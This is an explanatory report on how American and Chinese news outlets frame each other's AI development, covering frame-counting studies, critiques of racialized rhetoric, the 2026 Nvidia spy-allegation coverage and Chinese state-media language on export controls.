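# How American and Chinese News Media Portray Each Other's AI Development

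## Mirror images, news frames and the two press systems

The United States and China have the world's two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and journalists in each country write a great deal about the other's. American outlets often portray Chinese AI as a rival's advance or as a threat. Chinese outlets often portray American labs and limits on chip sales as part of an attempt to hold China back. Most readers in either country never meet the other's engineers or officials, so they depend on this coverage for much of what they know about the other country's AI.

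The two portrayals can look like mirror images of each other, and researchers can check this by reading and counting articles. It is harder to establish how the story of a race affects coverage of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. That danger would fall on both countries, whichever was ahead.

Four dates help in placing any given study or article:

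- **July 2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department greatly widens its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases R1, a model that rivals leading American ones.
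- **September and November 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet, with AI among their subjects.

Most of the careful counts of news coverage stop before 2025, so they contain nothing on DeepSeek's R1 or on the 2026 meetings.

### Bronfenbrenner's mirror image

The idea of a mirror image between rival countries owes much to Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Cornell University psychologist who published a paper on Soviet-American relations in 1961. He came from a Moscow family that moved to the United States when he was a child. In *Urie Bronfenbrenner*, an oral history for the Society for Research in Child Development, he credited his parents with giving him two cultures. He spoke Russian, so on a visit to the Soviet Union in 1960 he could talk to people in public places without an interpreter. According to Time, he made nine visits from that year on.

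Bronfenbrenner was struck by how familiar the Soviet complaints sounded. Each side believed that the other was the aggressor, that the other's government exploited and deceived its people, and that most of those people did not really support the regime. Each also believed that the other's word could not be trusted and that its policy bordered on madness. Fisher (2008), in *Contributions of Social Psychology to The Analysis and Resolution of International Conflict*, calls Bronfenbrenner's paper a classic and notes that researchers have since documented similar pairs of images in other conflicts. Yilmaz (2005), in *Enemy Images and Conflict*, gives a longer list of shared Cold War charges, including expansionism, immorality and materialism, though he draws it from both Bronfenbrenner and a later author.

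Bronfenbrenner told a story about how such images affect the way people interpret ordinary facts. Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints it from a 1963 magazine article. American pupils were discussing why Russians had trees along a road. One child thought the trees stopped people from seeing what lay beyond, and another thought that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about the trees along American roads, the children talked about shade and dust.

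Psychologists call the general pattern the "ultimate attribution error". Fisher explains that a prejudiced person attributes a rival group's bad acts to its character and its good acts to circumstances, and does the reverse for their own group. Yilmaz applies this to officials in Washington, who took Soviet belligerence as proof of an aggressive nature and Soviet conciliation as a sign of military weakness. Such an image is very hard to change because people take both kinds of behavior as confirming it.

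The 1961 paper is thin evidence, though. Bronfenbrenner compared what Soviet citizens told him with opinions he knew from home. He did not draw a random sample or put the same fixed questions to a matching group of Americans. A US government report in the State Department's historical collection, on an American exhibition that toured the Soviet Union in 1978–79, describes weaknesses in similar material. Visitors were sometimes less than candid with the American guides, and those who started conversations were often activists rather than typical citizens. The report still describes the information as being of considerable value, which seems a fair judgment of Bronfenbrenner's material too. Such conversations can show that a belief exists and what it consists of, but they are a poor guide to how many people hold it.

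When two countries make mirror-image accusations, one of them can still be right. Yilmaz concedes that "paranoids" may have real enemies. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, dismissed as a myth the 1960s belief that the American and Soviet systems were converging. Matching rhetoric on AI would likewise not establish whether the two governments behave alike.

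### Frames

Eckhardt and White (1967) tested the mirror-image hypothesis on John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in *A test of the mirror-image hypothesis*. To test it on news coverage, researchers mostly compare frames. A frame is the selection and emphasis in a news story that suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. For example, one reporter might lead with a new Chinese model's score against American models, while another with the same facts leads with how easily users can strip out its safeguards. Both stories can be accurate, but their readers will worry about different things.

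Four frames matter most for coverage of AI in the two countries. The headlines in the table are invented.

| Frame | How it presents AI | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A contest between countries with a winner and a loser | "China Closes In on America's AI Lead" |
| Threat | The other country's AI as a danger to one's own security, economy or values | "Chinese Chatbots Could Pass Americans' Secrets to Beijing" |
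| Cooperation | The two countries working together, or able to, on any aspect of technology | "US and Chinese Hospitals Team Up on Cancer-Spotting AI" |
| Shared risk | AI itself as a danger to both countries, whoever builds it | "No Country Could Control a Rogue AI, Scientists Warn" |

The race and threat frames often appear together, but a story can use one without the other. A business reporter can cover the race without presenting the rival as a threat, and the chatbot headline would still describe a threat if China were years behind. The cooperation and shared-risk frames are also easy to confuse. The hospitals in the cancer story cooperate without anyone fearing AI, while the scientists in the last headline describe a common danger but don't propose joint work. If a researcher categorizes both stories as "positive coverage of US-China relations", the results won't show how often readers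 encounter the idea that AI could endanger everyone.

One article can also carry several frames. A senator might argue that America must win the race because China would build dangerous AI carelessly, which combines the race and threat frames and perhaps hints at shared risk. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to record every frame or only the dominant one, and that choice alone can change the totals substantially.

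### How researchers count frames

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many news texts, by people or software, to count what they say and how. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, used this method in its issue brief *Mainframes*. *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for what it calls the competition frame. The articles came from the international news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the magazine Foreign Affairs. This is a reasonable sample for studying elite opinion, which was the purpose. But it includes no general newspaper and nothing in Chinese, so it cannot show what most Americans or most Chinese people were reading.

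In the CSET results, the number of articles with the competition frame grew over the period, but the frame's share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The count alone would give the false impression that the press was increasingly focused on competition, because other kinds of AI story grew faster after 2015.

The next step is a codebook, the written rules that tell coders what belongs in each category. CSET's competition frame covers military language ("arms race"), historical comparisons ("Sputnik moment"), territorial contests, fights over resources such as talent, and any other rivalry between two or more actors. Because those actors can be companies, the frame is broader than the race frame defined above, and some of the articles CSET counted would be about rivalry between two firms, with no national contest. CSET also recorded whether each article used the frame to motivate a change,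 explain the state of the world, or criticize the frame itself. Without that extra code, an essay attacking the idea of an AI arms race would be counted like any other use of the frame. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the share of articles that used the frame to motivate or criticize was rising.

Coders then have to show that they apply the rules alike. Usually two people code the same batch of articles separately and compare results. Raw agreement flatters them when a frame is rare, so researchers correct for luck. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

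κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds the shared-risk frame in 10 of them, but they agree on only 5 of those. They also agree on 85 articles without the frame, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two coders who each marked a tenth of the articles at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and many researchers want a value nearer 0.8. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the coders read the articles correctly, since coders who share an assumption can agree perfectly on a reading that a Chinese editor would find absurd.

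Software allows far larger samples. In the simplest method, the researcher lists keywords, such as "arms race", "supremacy" and "overtake", and a program counts the articles that contain them. This is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it ignores context. The program will miss a story that describes a contest in other words and will wrongly count one that quotes "arms race" to mock it. Chinese writers often describe great-power rivalry as *boyi*, which also means a game in the sense of game theory, and dependence on foreign chips as *qia bozi*, being seized by the neck. A keyword list translated directly from English would contain neither term, and would make the Chinese press look calmer than it is. Language models can now code articles by meaning rather than by keyword, but researchers still need to check a portion of the results by hand.

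Counting cannot show what an editor intended or what a reader believed afterward. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a coder can record that an article leaves out catastrophic risk but cannot know whether a reporter ever proposed including it.

### Two press systems

Private owners run most American news organizations, and the Constitution sharply limits the government's power to censor them. General newspapers such as the New York Times and the Washington Post write for a broad public and cover AI alongside politics, work and schools. The business press, including the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, writes largely for people with money at stake, so it tends to focus on who is ahead. Wire services such as the Associated Press and Reuters sell their reports to other outlets. Reuters is not strictly an American company, but American papers run many of its stories. One wire story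 can appear in hundreds of places, so researchers have to decide whether to count it as one article or hundreds.

CSET found that Defense One, which mixes news with opinion and analysis, used the competition frame to urge action, or criticized the frame, more often than Reuters did. A change in the mix of outlets can therefore be mistaken for a change in the national mood.

In China the Communist Party regards guiding the press as part of its job, and its propaganda officials instruct editors on what to cover and how. Party and state media are outlets run by the party or the government. People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee. Xinhua is the state news agency, and other outlets often reprint its text on sensitive subjects. China Daily is the best known of the state outlets aimed mainly at foreigners. Global Times, a combative tabloid from the People's Daily group,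 has Chinese and English editions.

Western researchers rely on the English-language outlets because they can read them, which risks misjudging what Chinese readers are told. Zhang and Shaw (2024), in *Xi–Biden Summit coverage*, compared how People's Daily and China Daily reported the November 2023 meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden. Both were positive, but People's Daily concentrated on agreement and cooperation for its domestic readers, while China Daily also covered disputes and used conflict frames, in line with Western news conventions. Anyone who read only China Daily would have overestimated how much People's Daily emphasized conflict. The summit was a single diplomatic event after a decade of mostly negative portrayals of the United States, so the gap may be smaller or reversed in routine coverage of AI.

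Commercial media such as the business magazine Caixin and the technology site 36Kr depend on subscribers and advertisers. They have more freedom than People's Daily, but state-owned groups control many market-oriented titles, and private websites are not allowed to do their own reporting on politics. Chinese reporters have still done some tough reporting on AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes a study of 23 influential investigations that appeared on the social media app WeChat between 2019 and 2023. The best known, from People Magazine, showed delivery riders risking their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. After it spread, two large companies promised changes.

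The researchers picked those 23 reports because they were influential investigations, so their skeptical tone is weak evidence about Chinese coverage as a whole. They do show that critical AI journalism exists in China and what it tends to cover. The investigations focused on dating, gig work and workplace surveillance, while American investigative reporters looked more at discrimination. Chinese outlets also seldom followed regulation closely before an official decision. Chinese journalists can thus report on harm from AI at home to some degree, at least when the story fits what regulators already want, as Sixth Tone notes was true of the investigations that led to concrete changes.

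The South China Morning Post fits none of these Chinese categories, although studies sometimes use it to represent China. It is an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, and the e-commerce company Alibaba has owned it since 2016. Mainland censors block its website, so its readers are mostly elsewhere. It also runs stories from international wire services, so if a study finds that the Post and an American newspaper frame AI alike, part of the reason may be that both printed the same Reuters story. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law has narrowed what the paper's journalists can safely write, but its coverage still does not represent what people in mainland China read.

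### A test for mirror images

For two portrayals of AI to count as mirror images, they should meet three conditions.

1. **The same frame.** Both sides describe the same kind of problem. An American story about Chinese spyware and a Chinese story about American chip controls are both hostile, but the danger in the American story is the rival's technology, and in the Chinese one it is being denied technology.
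2. **Reversed roles.** Each side casts itself in the part that the other side claims. If American and Chinese reporters agree that America leads and China is catching up, they share a frame and a cast, and nothing has been reversed.
3. **Comparable frequency.** The frame takes up a similar share of AI coverage in similar outlets over the same period. There is no agreed cutoff. Shares of 40% and 35% would surely pass, and 40% and 4% would not.

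Bronfenbrenner's five charges easily meet the conditions on frame and roles. He could not check the condition on frequency, which is the one writers on AI coverage most often skip, because matching quotations are much easier to find than matching samples.

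## How American news outlets portray Chinese AI

Researchers have done two large-scale counts of frames in American news, one covering AI generally and the other covering Chinese technology. Neither appears to include anything published after 2020, although the stated range of the Chinese technology count extends through 2023. For later coverage, individual stories can show how reporters use a frame but not how often.

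### A keyword count of AI frames, 2012 to 2020

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), CSET's much larger follow-up to *Mainframes*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It looked in those articles for the competition frame and three others: "Killer Robots", about weapons that choose their own targets; "World Without Work", about machines replacing workers; and "Economic Gold Rush", about AI as a source of enormous wealth. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, used any of the four. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 articles, followed by World Without Work (688), Economic Gold Rush (670) and Killer Robots (480). An article that used two frames counts once under each.

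To count uses of the competition frame, a program looked for mentions of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". That is only three or four words, so the program would catch "AI arms race" but could miss the same idea in a longer sentence. It could also wrongly count a company's announcement that its AI gave customers a strategic advantage.

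The CSET researchers read 250 of the AI articles in which the program had found no frame and judged that it should have caught six of them. At that rate, 2.4%, the program would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles in that group, almost as many as it found. This estimate rests on only six articles, so the real total could be much higher or lower. Still, the 2.6% figure is probably too low, and the true share could be nearer 5%.

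The competition frame again included business rivalry. Google was the organization mentioned most often in competition articles. AI companies made up 36% of all mentions of organizations in those articles and foreign governments only 1.4%, though a reporter can write about China without naming a government body. Imbrie and colleagues did not count stories about China separately, so the 1,702 uses of the frame are not a count of stories about a race with China. They suggested that future research separate national from corporate competition.

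Some uses of the competition frame came from press releases rather than journalists. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the uses, or 22%, and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied another 129. CNN supplied 119 and the New York Times 105. The database did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post. Press releases also inflate the total number of AI articles, which lowers the percentage that use the frame. On CSET's rounded figures, about 3% of the Times's AI articles used the competition frame, compared with about 1% of PR Newswire's.

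Of the 1,702 uses, 728 came in 2020, but those were only 1.3% of that year's AI articles. The frame's share had peaked in 2015, as in *Mainframes*.

Imbrie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that outlets for general audiences seemed to have converged on the competition frame, and they worried that this could undermine international work on AI safety. Their totals for individual outlets only partly support the claim of convergence. CNN and Forbes used competition more than any other frame, but the New York Times used Killer Robots more often (121 times), as did the Christian Science Monitor and Slate, and Fox News wrote more about lost jobs. These totals cover nine years and could hide a late shift, but they don't suggest that the outlets all favored the same frame.

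Of the study's four frames, Killer Robots comes closest to describing AI as a shared risk, because its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". It was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015, but by 2020 it was the least common of the four, with 96 uses.

### How two newspapers covered Chinese technology

Xie and Jiang (2025) collected 2,106 articles about Chinese digital technology from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, using search terms such as AI, 5G, big data and blockchain. They assigned each article to one of four frames. One of these, "confrontation", covers trade disputes and open clashes over technology.

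| Frame | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 396 (39%) | 615 (57%) | 1,011 (48%) |
| Threat | 278 (27%) | 251 (23%) | 529 (25%) |
| Confrontation | 274 (27%) | 185 (17%) | 459 (22%) |
| Cooperation | 71 (7%) | 36 (3%) | 107 (5%) |

The Journal covered competition far more than the Times, but nearly all of the gap comes from business coverage. Xie and Jiang divided the competition articles into those about multinational companies competing in a free market and those about competition in digital technology. The Journal ran 287 articles of the first kind and the Times 109. Competition in digital technology, which is closer to the race frame, accounted for 30% of the Journal's whole sample and 28% of the Times's. The share for the two papers together was 29%, compared with 48% for both kinds of competition.

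Most of the threat articles were about data: 200 focused on national cybersecurity and 135 on the security of personal information, while 68 focused on military security. Xie and Jiang closely analyze one example, a 2016 Times story about software from a Shanghai company, Adups, that came installed on some Android phones and sent users' text messages, contacts and locations to servers in China. They read the story as promoting a "China threat theory". But the story also quoted a lawyer for Adups, who denied any affiliation with the Chinese government, and the software did collect the data, so describing it as a threat could be fair. To show bias, a researcher would need to compare the coverage with the facts, or with coverage of an American company that had done the same thing.

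Stories about cooperation were rare, and most concerned shared technical projects or companies placing resources abroad rather than agreements between governments. Only 12 articles, about one in 175, were about countries developing technology policy together. Nine appeared in the Times and three in the Journal. The codebook had no category for dangers that AI poses to both countries, so any such story would have been counted under one of the other four frames and cannot be identified from the totals.

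Xie and Jiang classified the tone of 75% of the articles as neutral toward China's technology, 20% as negative and 5% as positive. The negative share was 27% at the Times and 13% at the Journal. The threat and confrontation frames together account for 988 articles, but only 420 articles in the whole sample were negative. At least 568 of those 988 were therefore not negative. Reporters at both papers evidently often described a Chinese threat, or a clash with China, in neutral language.

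Xie and Jiang argue that even neutral articles reinforce a story of rivalry by drawing attention to some subjects over others, and that negative articles were more influential because they were longer and cited more varied sources. The argument about attention is plausible, but the one about influence is weak because their source percentages cover all the articles, not just the negative ones, and they did not measure what readers thought.

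Companies were the source of the frame in 43% of articles, governments in 31%, experts and scholars in 10%, and nongovernmental and international organizations in 1%. The Journal relied more on companies (48%, against 37% in the Times), and the Times more on governments and experts. Academics and nonprofit groups are among the most likely to raise long-term dangers from AI, but they were seldom the source of the frame in either paper.

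Xie and Jiang say their study covers January 2016 through December 2023, but its tables of stance by year stop at 2020. The yearly figures in those tables add up to 2,106, the size of the entire sample, so the results seem to include no articles from 2021, 2022 or 2023. If so, the study ends before the October 2022 export controls and before ChatGPT made AI a daily news subject. The results for 2016 to 2020 show no clear growth in hostility. The share of negative articles in the Times rose from 20% in 2016 to 31% in 2017 and fell back to 22% by 2020, while the share in the Journal fell slightly. Neither change is statistically significant.

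Another reason for caution is that each article received only one frame, so the totals don't show how many stories presented China as both a competitor and a threat. The sample also mixes AI with 5G networks, undersea cables and phone software, and the published totals do not separate them. Coverage of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei may well have affected the figures for those years more than coverage of any Chinese AI lab did.

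### McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Writers may draw on older ideas without being hostile, and counts of tone and theme can't detect this. Kerry McInerney, a researcher in AI ethics, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that American talk of an AI arms race revives a long tradition of anti-Chinese racism. Her title adapts "Yellow Peril", an old term for Western fears of invasion or domination by people from East Asia.

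McInerney begins with the idea of a clash of civilizations, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. Governments with competing interests can bargain, but if commentators describe China and the West as civilizations with opposite natures, there seems to be little to bargain about. She then turns to "techno-Orientalism", a term scholars coined in the 1990s for the West's mixture of fascination with and dread of a technologically advanced Japan. She argues that writers have transferred this picture to China, along with its devious, untrustworthy stock characters.

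Finally, she argues that the rhetoric portrays Chinese people, including Americans of Chinese descent, as extensions of the Chinese state. She points to the murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, in Detroit in 1982. The two autoworkers who beat him to death blamed him for the success of Japanese cars. She also cites the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in 2018. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

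Some of McInerney's examples fit her argument closely. The commentator Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties. In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that the US military would use AI more ethically because America was a "Judeo-Christian society". Both men explain AI policy by the supposed character of a people, which is what McInerney means by a civilizational frame.

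Other examples are much weaker. She treats a think tank president's remark that Sputnik woke America's "animal spirits" as a biological metaphor with echoes of race science, but the phrase is a cliché in economics. She also cites a passage in which the military analyst Paul Scharre borrows the idea of an arms race from evolutionary biology, but Scharre was explaining how pressure for speed could push countries to automate warfare, not comparing peoples.

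Most of the speakers she quotes are officials, executives, politicians and opinion writers, so her article is better evidence about American political rhetoric than about news reporting. A journalist who quotes a general's remark spreads it, but may be quoting it because it is alarming. In 2022 and 2023 she received daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", skimmed the headlines and chose the relevant articles. This search will miss most articles about Chinese AI that don't mention a contest, which biases her sample toward the rhetoric she was looking for.

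If 75% of articles about Chinese technology in two major papers were neutral, as Xie and Jiang found, then open hostility was not the norm, at least through 2020. This only partly addresses McInerney's argument, because she says she is studying shared assumptions and structures of power rather than individual prejudice. A writer can assume that Chinese engineers abroad work for Beijing without sounding hostile, and the figures don't show how often neutral articles contain such assumptions. To find out, coders would have to take a random sample and record, for example, how often writers switch from discussing the Chinese government to discussing "the Chinese".

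The comparison with Japan is McInerney's best argument that geopolitics alone does not explain the language. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and a military ally, yet Americans still described its technology as a menace. But it was also America's strongest commercial rival, so a skeptic could say that Americans become alarmed whenever any country threatens their lead. A useful test would be to examine how American outlets describe Russian or European technology, which McInerney does not do.

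The civilizational language has continued since her research, and so have objections to it. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, a senior executive of the American software company Palantir told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) opens with this remark and attacks this way of talking.

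### American headlines in 2026

In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, NPR carried an Associated Press story about a dispute over Chinese AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported on a warning from the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, about the dangers of Chinese-developed AI. China's Foreign Ministry had called the warning "fearmongering". The story fits the threat frame because the danger it reports is Chinese AI, although the headline leads with Beijing's reply.

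A day later, *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quoted a report on what seems to be the same dispute. According to the report, American executives wanted companies to agree to slow AI down, and Chinese leaders and commentators close to the government had rejected the idea. A reader could conclude from either item that China was the obstacle. But it is hard to fit executives in the leading country wanting to slow the technology itself into a simple story of a race.

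### The Jensen Huang affair

The most prominent China story in American AI coverage in autumn 2026 was about Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips on which most leading AI models run. Export controls limit which of these chips it can sell to China. On October 29, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had been watching Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who was a top executive at Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. According to ChinaTechNews' summary of the report, *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), officials were examining whether she had steered advanced Nvidia chips to China. They had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset and had discovered that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

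The Times opened like a spy thriller. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduced the first lines, which began with the "striking intelligence" that the agencies had gathered and only then came to the chips. Other outlets repeated the claim with varying degrees of confidence:

- Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, written for the technology site Engadget, hedged in the headline and used the line below it to point out that Trump had reportedly chosen to do nothing.
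- TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) put the claim that she was a spy in the mouths of officials.
- Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* also credited the intelligence agencies, but added "honeypot operation", a term for a seduction that a spy service arranges. The same headline calls her a "Chinese spy" in one half and a "spy suspect" in the other.

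All of these belong to the threat frame, but the race frame explains why the story mattered so much. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews, Washington had been trying to deny China the technology it needed to match or surpass the United States in AI. The summary also mentions Huang's successful lobbying for looser limits on chip sales. Officials were alarmed that American technology and inside information might be reaching Beijing. The story contains very little about Chinese AI because nothing Chinese engineers had built was at issue.

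Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and outlets again chose different angles. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) put security in the first sentence. It referred to an "alleged" spy and also mentioned a reported affair with an Nvidia employee, a workplace conduct matter unconnected with China. The AP told readers that it had not been able to confirm the reports independently. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026), from Fox Business, had "alleged Chinese spy" in the headline.

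Business reporters focused instead on the harm to Nvidia and the AI industry. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a report that ChinaTechNews republished, began with the loss of the industry's biggest champion and a fall in Nvidia's shares that was set to erase about $500 billion in value. It mentioned the suspected spying later. The headline and summary of PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), by an Associated Press reporter, mentioned neither China nor spying. A coder who read only the headlines would put these four stories from a single day under at least two frames, and might leave the last without one.

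The evidence for the spying claim did not get stronger as coverage grew. Tang (2026) reported on November 20, in *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*, that the Justice Department had not found sufficient evidence that Alice Huang was a spy. Trump told reporters who asked that he did not know whether anyone had determined it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original report, because intelligence agencies can reach a conclusion on material that would never support a criminal charge. But a reader who saw only the October headlines would have thought the question was more settled than it was.

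Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He disputes that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. He told senators on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The less sensational export-control part of the story had gained support, but the spy allegation remained unproven.

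Some of the headlines come close to what McInerney described. On November 9 the New York Post ran "HUANG HUANG BANG BANG" across its front page, and The Economist, a British magazine with many American readers, used the tagline "Two Huangs don't make a right". Two days later, in *AAJA calls for responsible language in coverage of China and national security* (2026), the Asian American Journalists Association objected to both for turning Asian surnames into jokes and casting suspicion on whole communities, though it called reporting on alleged espionage "legitimate and important". Marthoz (2026), in the French-language commentary *Et revoilà la “péril jaune”?*, asked whether the yellow peril was back.

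The puns alone are modest evidence of a racial trope, since the New York Post makes jokes out of all kinds of names. Tang's reporting is more telling because it concerns people who had no part in the case. April Moh, a marketing executive and board member of an Asian American civil rights group, said that colleagues had questioned women in technology about the security of their laptops on trips to China. Another woman had been jokingly asked, "So, are you a spy?" Tang gathered these accounts secondhand from advocates, so they cannot show how common such treatment was. But they do describe suspicion of a government spreading to an ethnic group, the part of McInerney's argument that her own press examples support least.

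American outlets also reported on the harm caused by suspicion of people of Chinese descent. Eight days after the Associated Press spread the phrase "alleged Chinese spy" to papers across the country, it sent them Tang's article about that harm, which traces the stereotype back to an 1875 immigration law. KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco, covered similar fears in *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026). In the AP article, Tang challenges the idea that people of Chinese descent are agents of a rival power, but does not question the contest over chips or mention dangers from AI that Americans and Chinese might share.

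## How Chinese news outlets portray American labs and export controls

Chinese state media present the chip controls behind the Nvidia affair as evidence that the United States is a hegemon, a dominant power that keeps rivals down. They often add that the controls fail and make China more self-reliant, and that China, unlike the United States, is willing to share its AI. The examples below come mostly from 2026 and, like the recent American stories, don't show how common such coverage is.

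### The blockade story

Many of the clearest examples come from two days in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter restrictions on China. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at Chinese AI! America's 'Tech Right' Serves Up a Cold War Script"), a Chinese-language commentary reposted from Global Times, accused Amodei of trying to protect Washington's monopoly on advanced technology. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, describes a longer campaign against Chinese technology, beginning with the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei. In this account, the campaign continued through Biden's "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of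 technologies.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, argued that the blockade fails in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026) ("America Strains to Suffocate China, Then Gets a Stitch Itself"). He wrote that Washington withheld chips because it assumed that computing power would decide the contest, but Chinese companies then matched American models using fewer chips, lower-precision arithmetic and cleverer designs, and their models were much cheaper to run. American labs, he wrote, built an enormous brain without a body to match, since the country lacked the electricity, factories and everyday uses for it. He contrasted this with China's 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025.

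Scarcity can make engineers economize, but Hu did not show that the controls caused these gains, or estimate what Chinese labs would have built with all the chips they wanted. A day later he conceded that China's basic computing power was far below America's. And if the controls helped China, Beijing would have little reason to complain about them. Someone defending this view could answer that the controls hurt China now but help it later, by guaranteeing customers for Chinese chipmakers. That is reasonable, but it means the controls are having some of the effect Washington intended.

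Chinese outlets make the claim about openness most plainly in material for foreigners. In *Who Is the Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, Tang Zhexiao (2026) wrote that China's models were equally accessible to all nations, while the United States kept Chinese users away from its own. The article appeared on the English site of Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. A longer version, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), contrasted China's 2023 proposal for global AI governance with American military use of AI. The claim about openness has some basis, since anyone can download many of the best Chinese models and the leading American labs do not serve users in China. But the Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT and makes companies register public chatbots with regulators.

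Much of the story's force comes from a few Chinese expressions. The table adds two sources: Hu's second column, *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Make the AI Slowdown a Cage for China's AI"; Hu, 2026), and Shen Gang's commentary on a state news portal, *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* ("Beware of Certain US Companies Disrupting Global AI Cooperation for Private Gain"; Shen, 2026).

| Expression | Literal meaning | Example from 2026 |
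|---|---|---|
| 卡脖子 (*qia bozi*) | Seize by the neck | September 13: Amodei would do this to China first and negotiate later (Beijing Daily) |
| 垄断霸权 (*longduan baquan*) | Monopoly hegemony | September 13: what Amodei's plan would protect for Washington (Beijing Daily) |
| 窒息 (*zhixi*) | Suffocate | September 13: what America is trying to do to China (Hu) |
| 逢山开路、遇水搭桥 (*feng shan kai lu, yu shui da qiao*) | Cut roads through mountains, build bridges over water | September 13: China's ability to advance despite obstacles (Hu) |
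| 牢笼 (*laolong*) | Cage | September 14: what a slowdown would become for Chinese AI (Hu) |
| 科技共治 (*keji gongzhi*) | Governing technology together | September 13: the ideal that Amodei had abandoned (Beijing Daily) |
| 私利 (*sili*) | Private gain | August 13: why some American firms disrupt cooperation (Shen) |

The first, third and fifth of these describe a trade rule as a physical attack. A reader who thinks of chip controls as strangling is unlikely to ask which chips they cover or whether any of the American security concerns are justified.

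### CGTN's AI videos before ChatGPT

Some parts of the story are older than the October 2022 chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. In March 2021, the researcher Carolijn van Noort searched for "Artificial Intelligence" on the YouTube channel of CGTN, China's international television broadcaster, and collected the first 50 videos. They were posted between 2016 and 2021 and ranged from short clips to long talk shows. She examined the images, text and speech for emotions and asked how each emotion contributed to China's image.

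Van Noort found three main emotions in CGTN's videos. One was hope, which CGTN used to present China as a serious competitor catching up with the United States. Presenters spoke of China joining a race, but the videos didn't describe one country's gain as the other's loss, and one Chinese academic told viewers that no country could monopolize AI.

Chinese news outlets expressed pride in the country's AI by listing its existing uses, from smart trash cans to airports and wastewater treatment, and by comparing China with the United States. One video cited an American think tank's figures showing that 32% of Chinese businesses used AI, compared with 22% of American businesses.

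The Chinese news videos mostly portrayed Americans as the fearful ones. One host asked whether the United States was "suddenly losing confidence in itself", and other presenters mocked the idea of a Chinese threat. The videos also discussed fears about AI itself, mainly about lost jobs and privacy, and one cited Stephen Hawking's prediction that powerful AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

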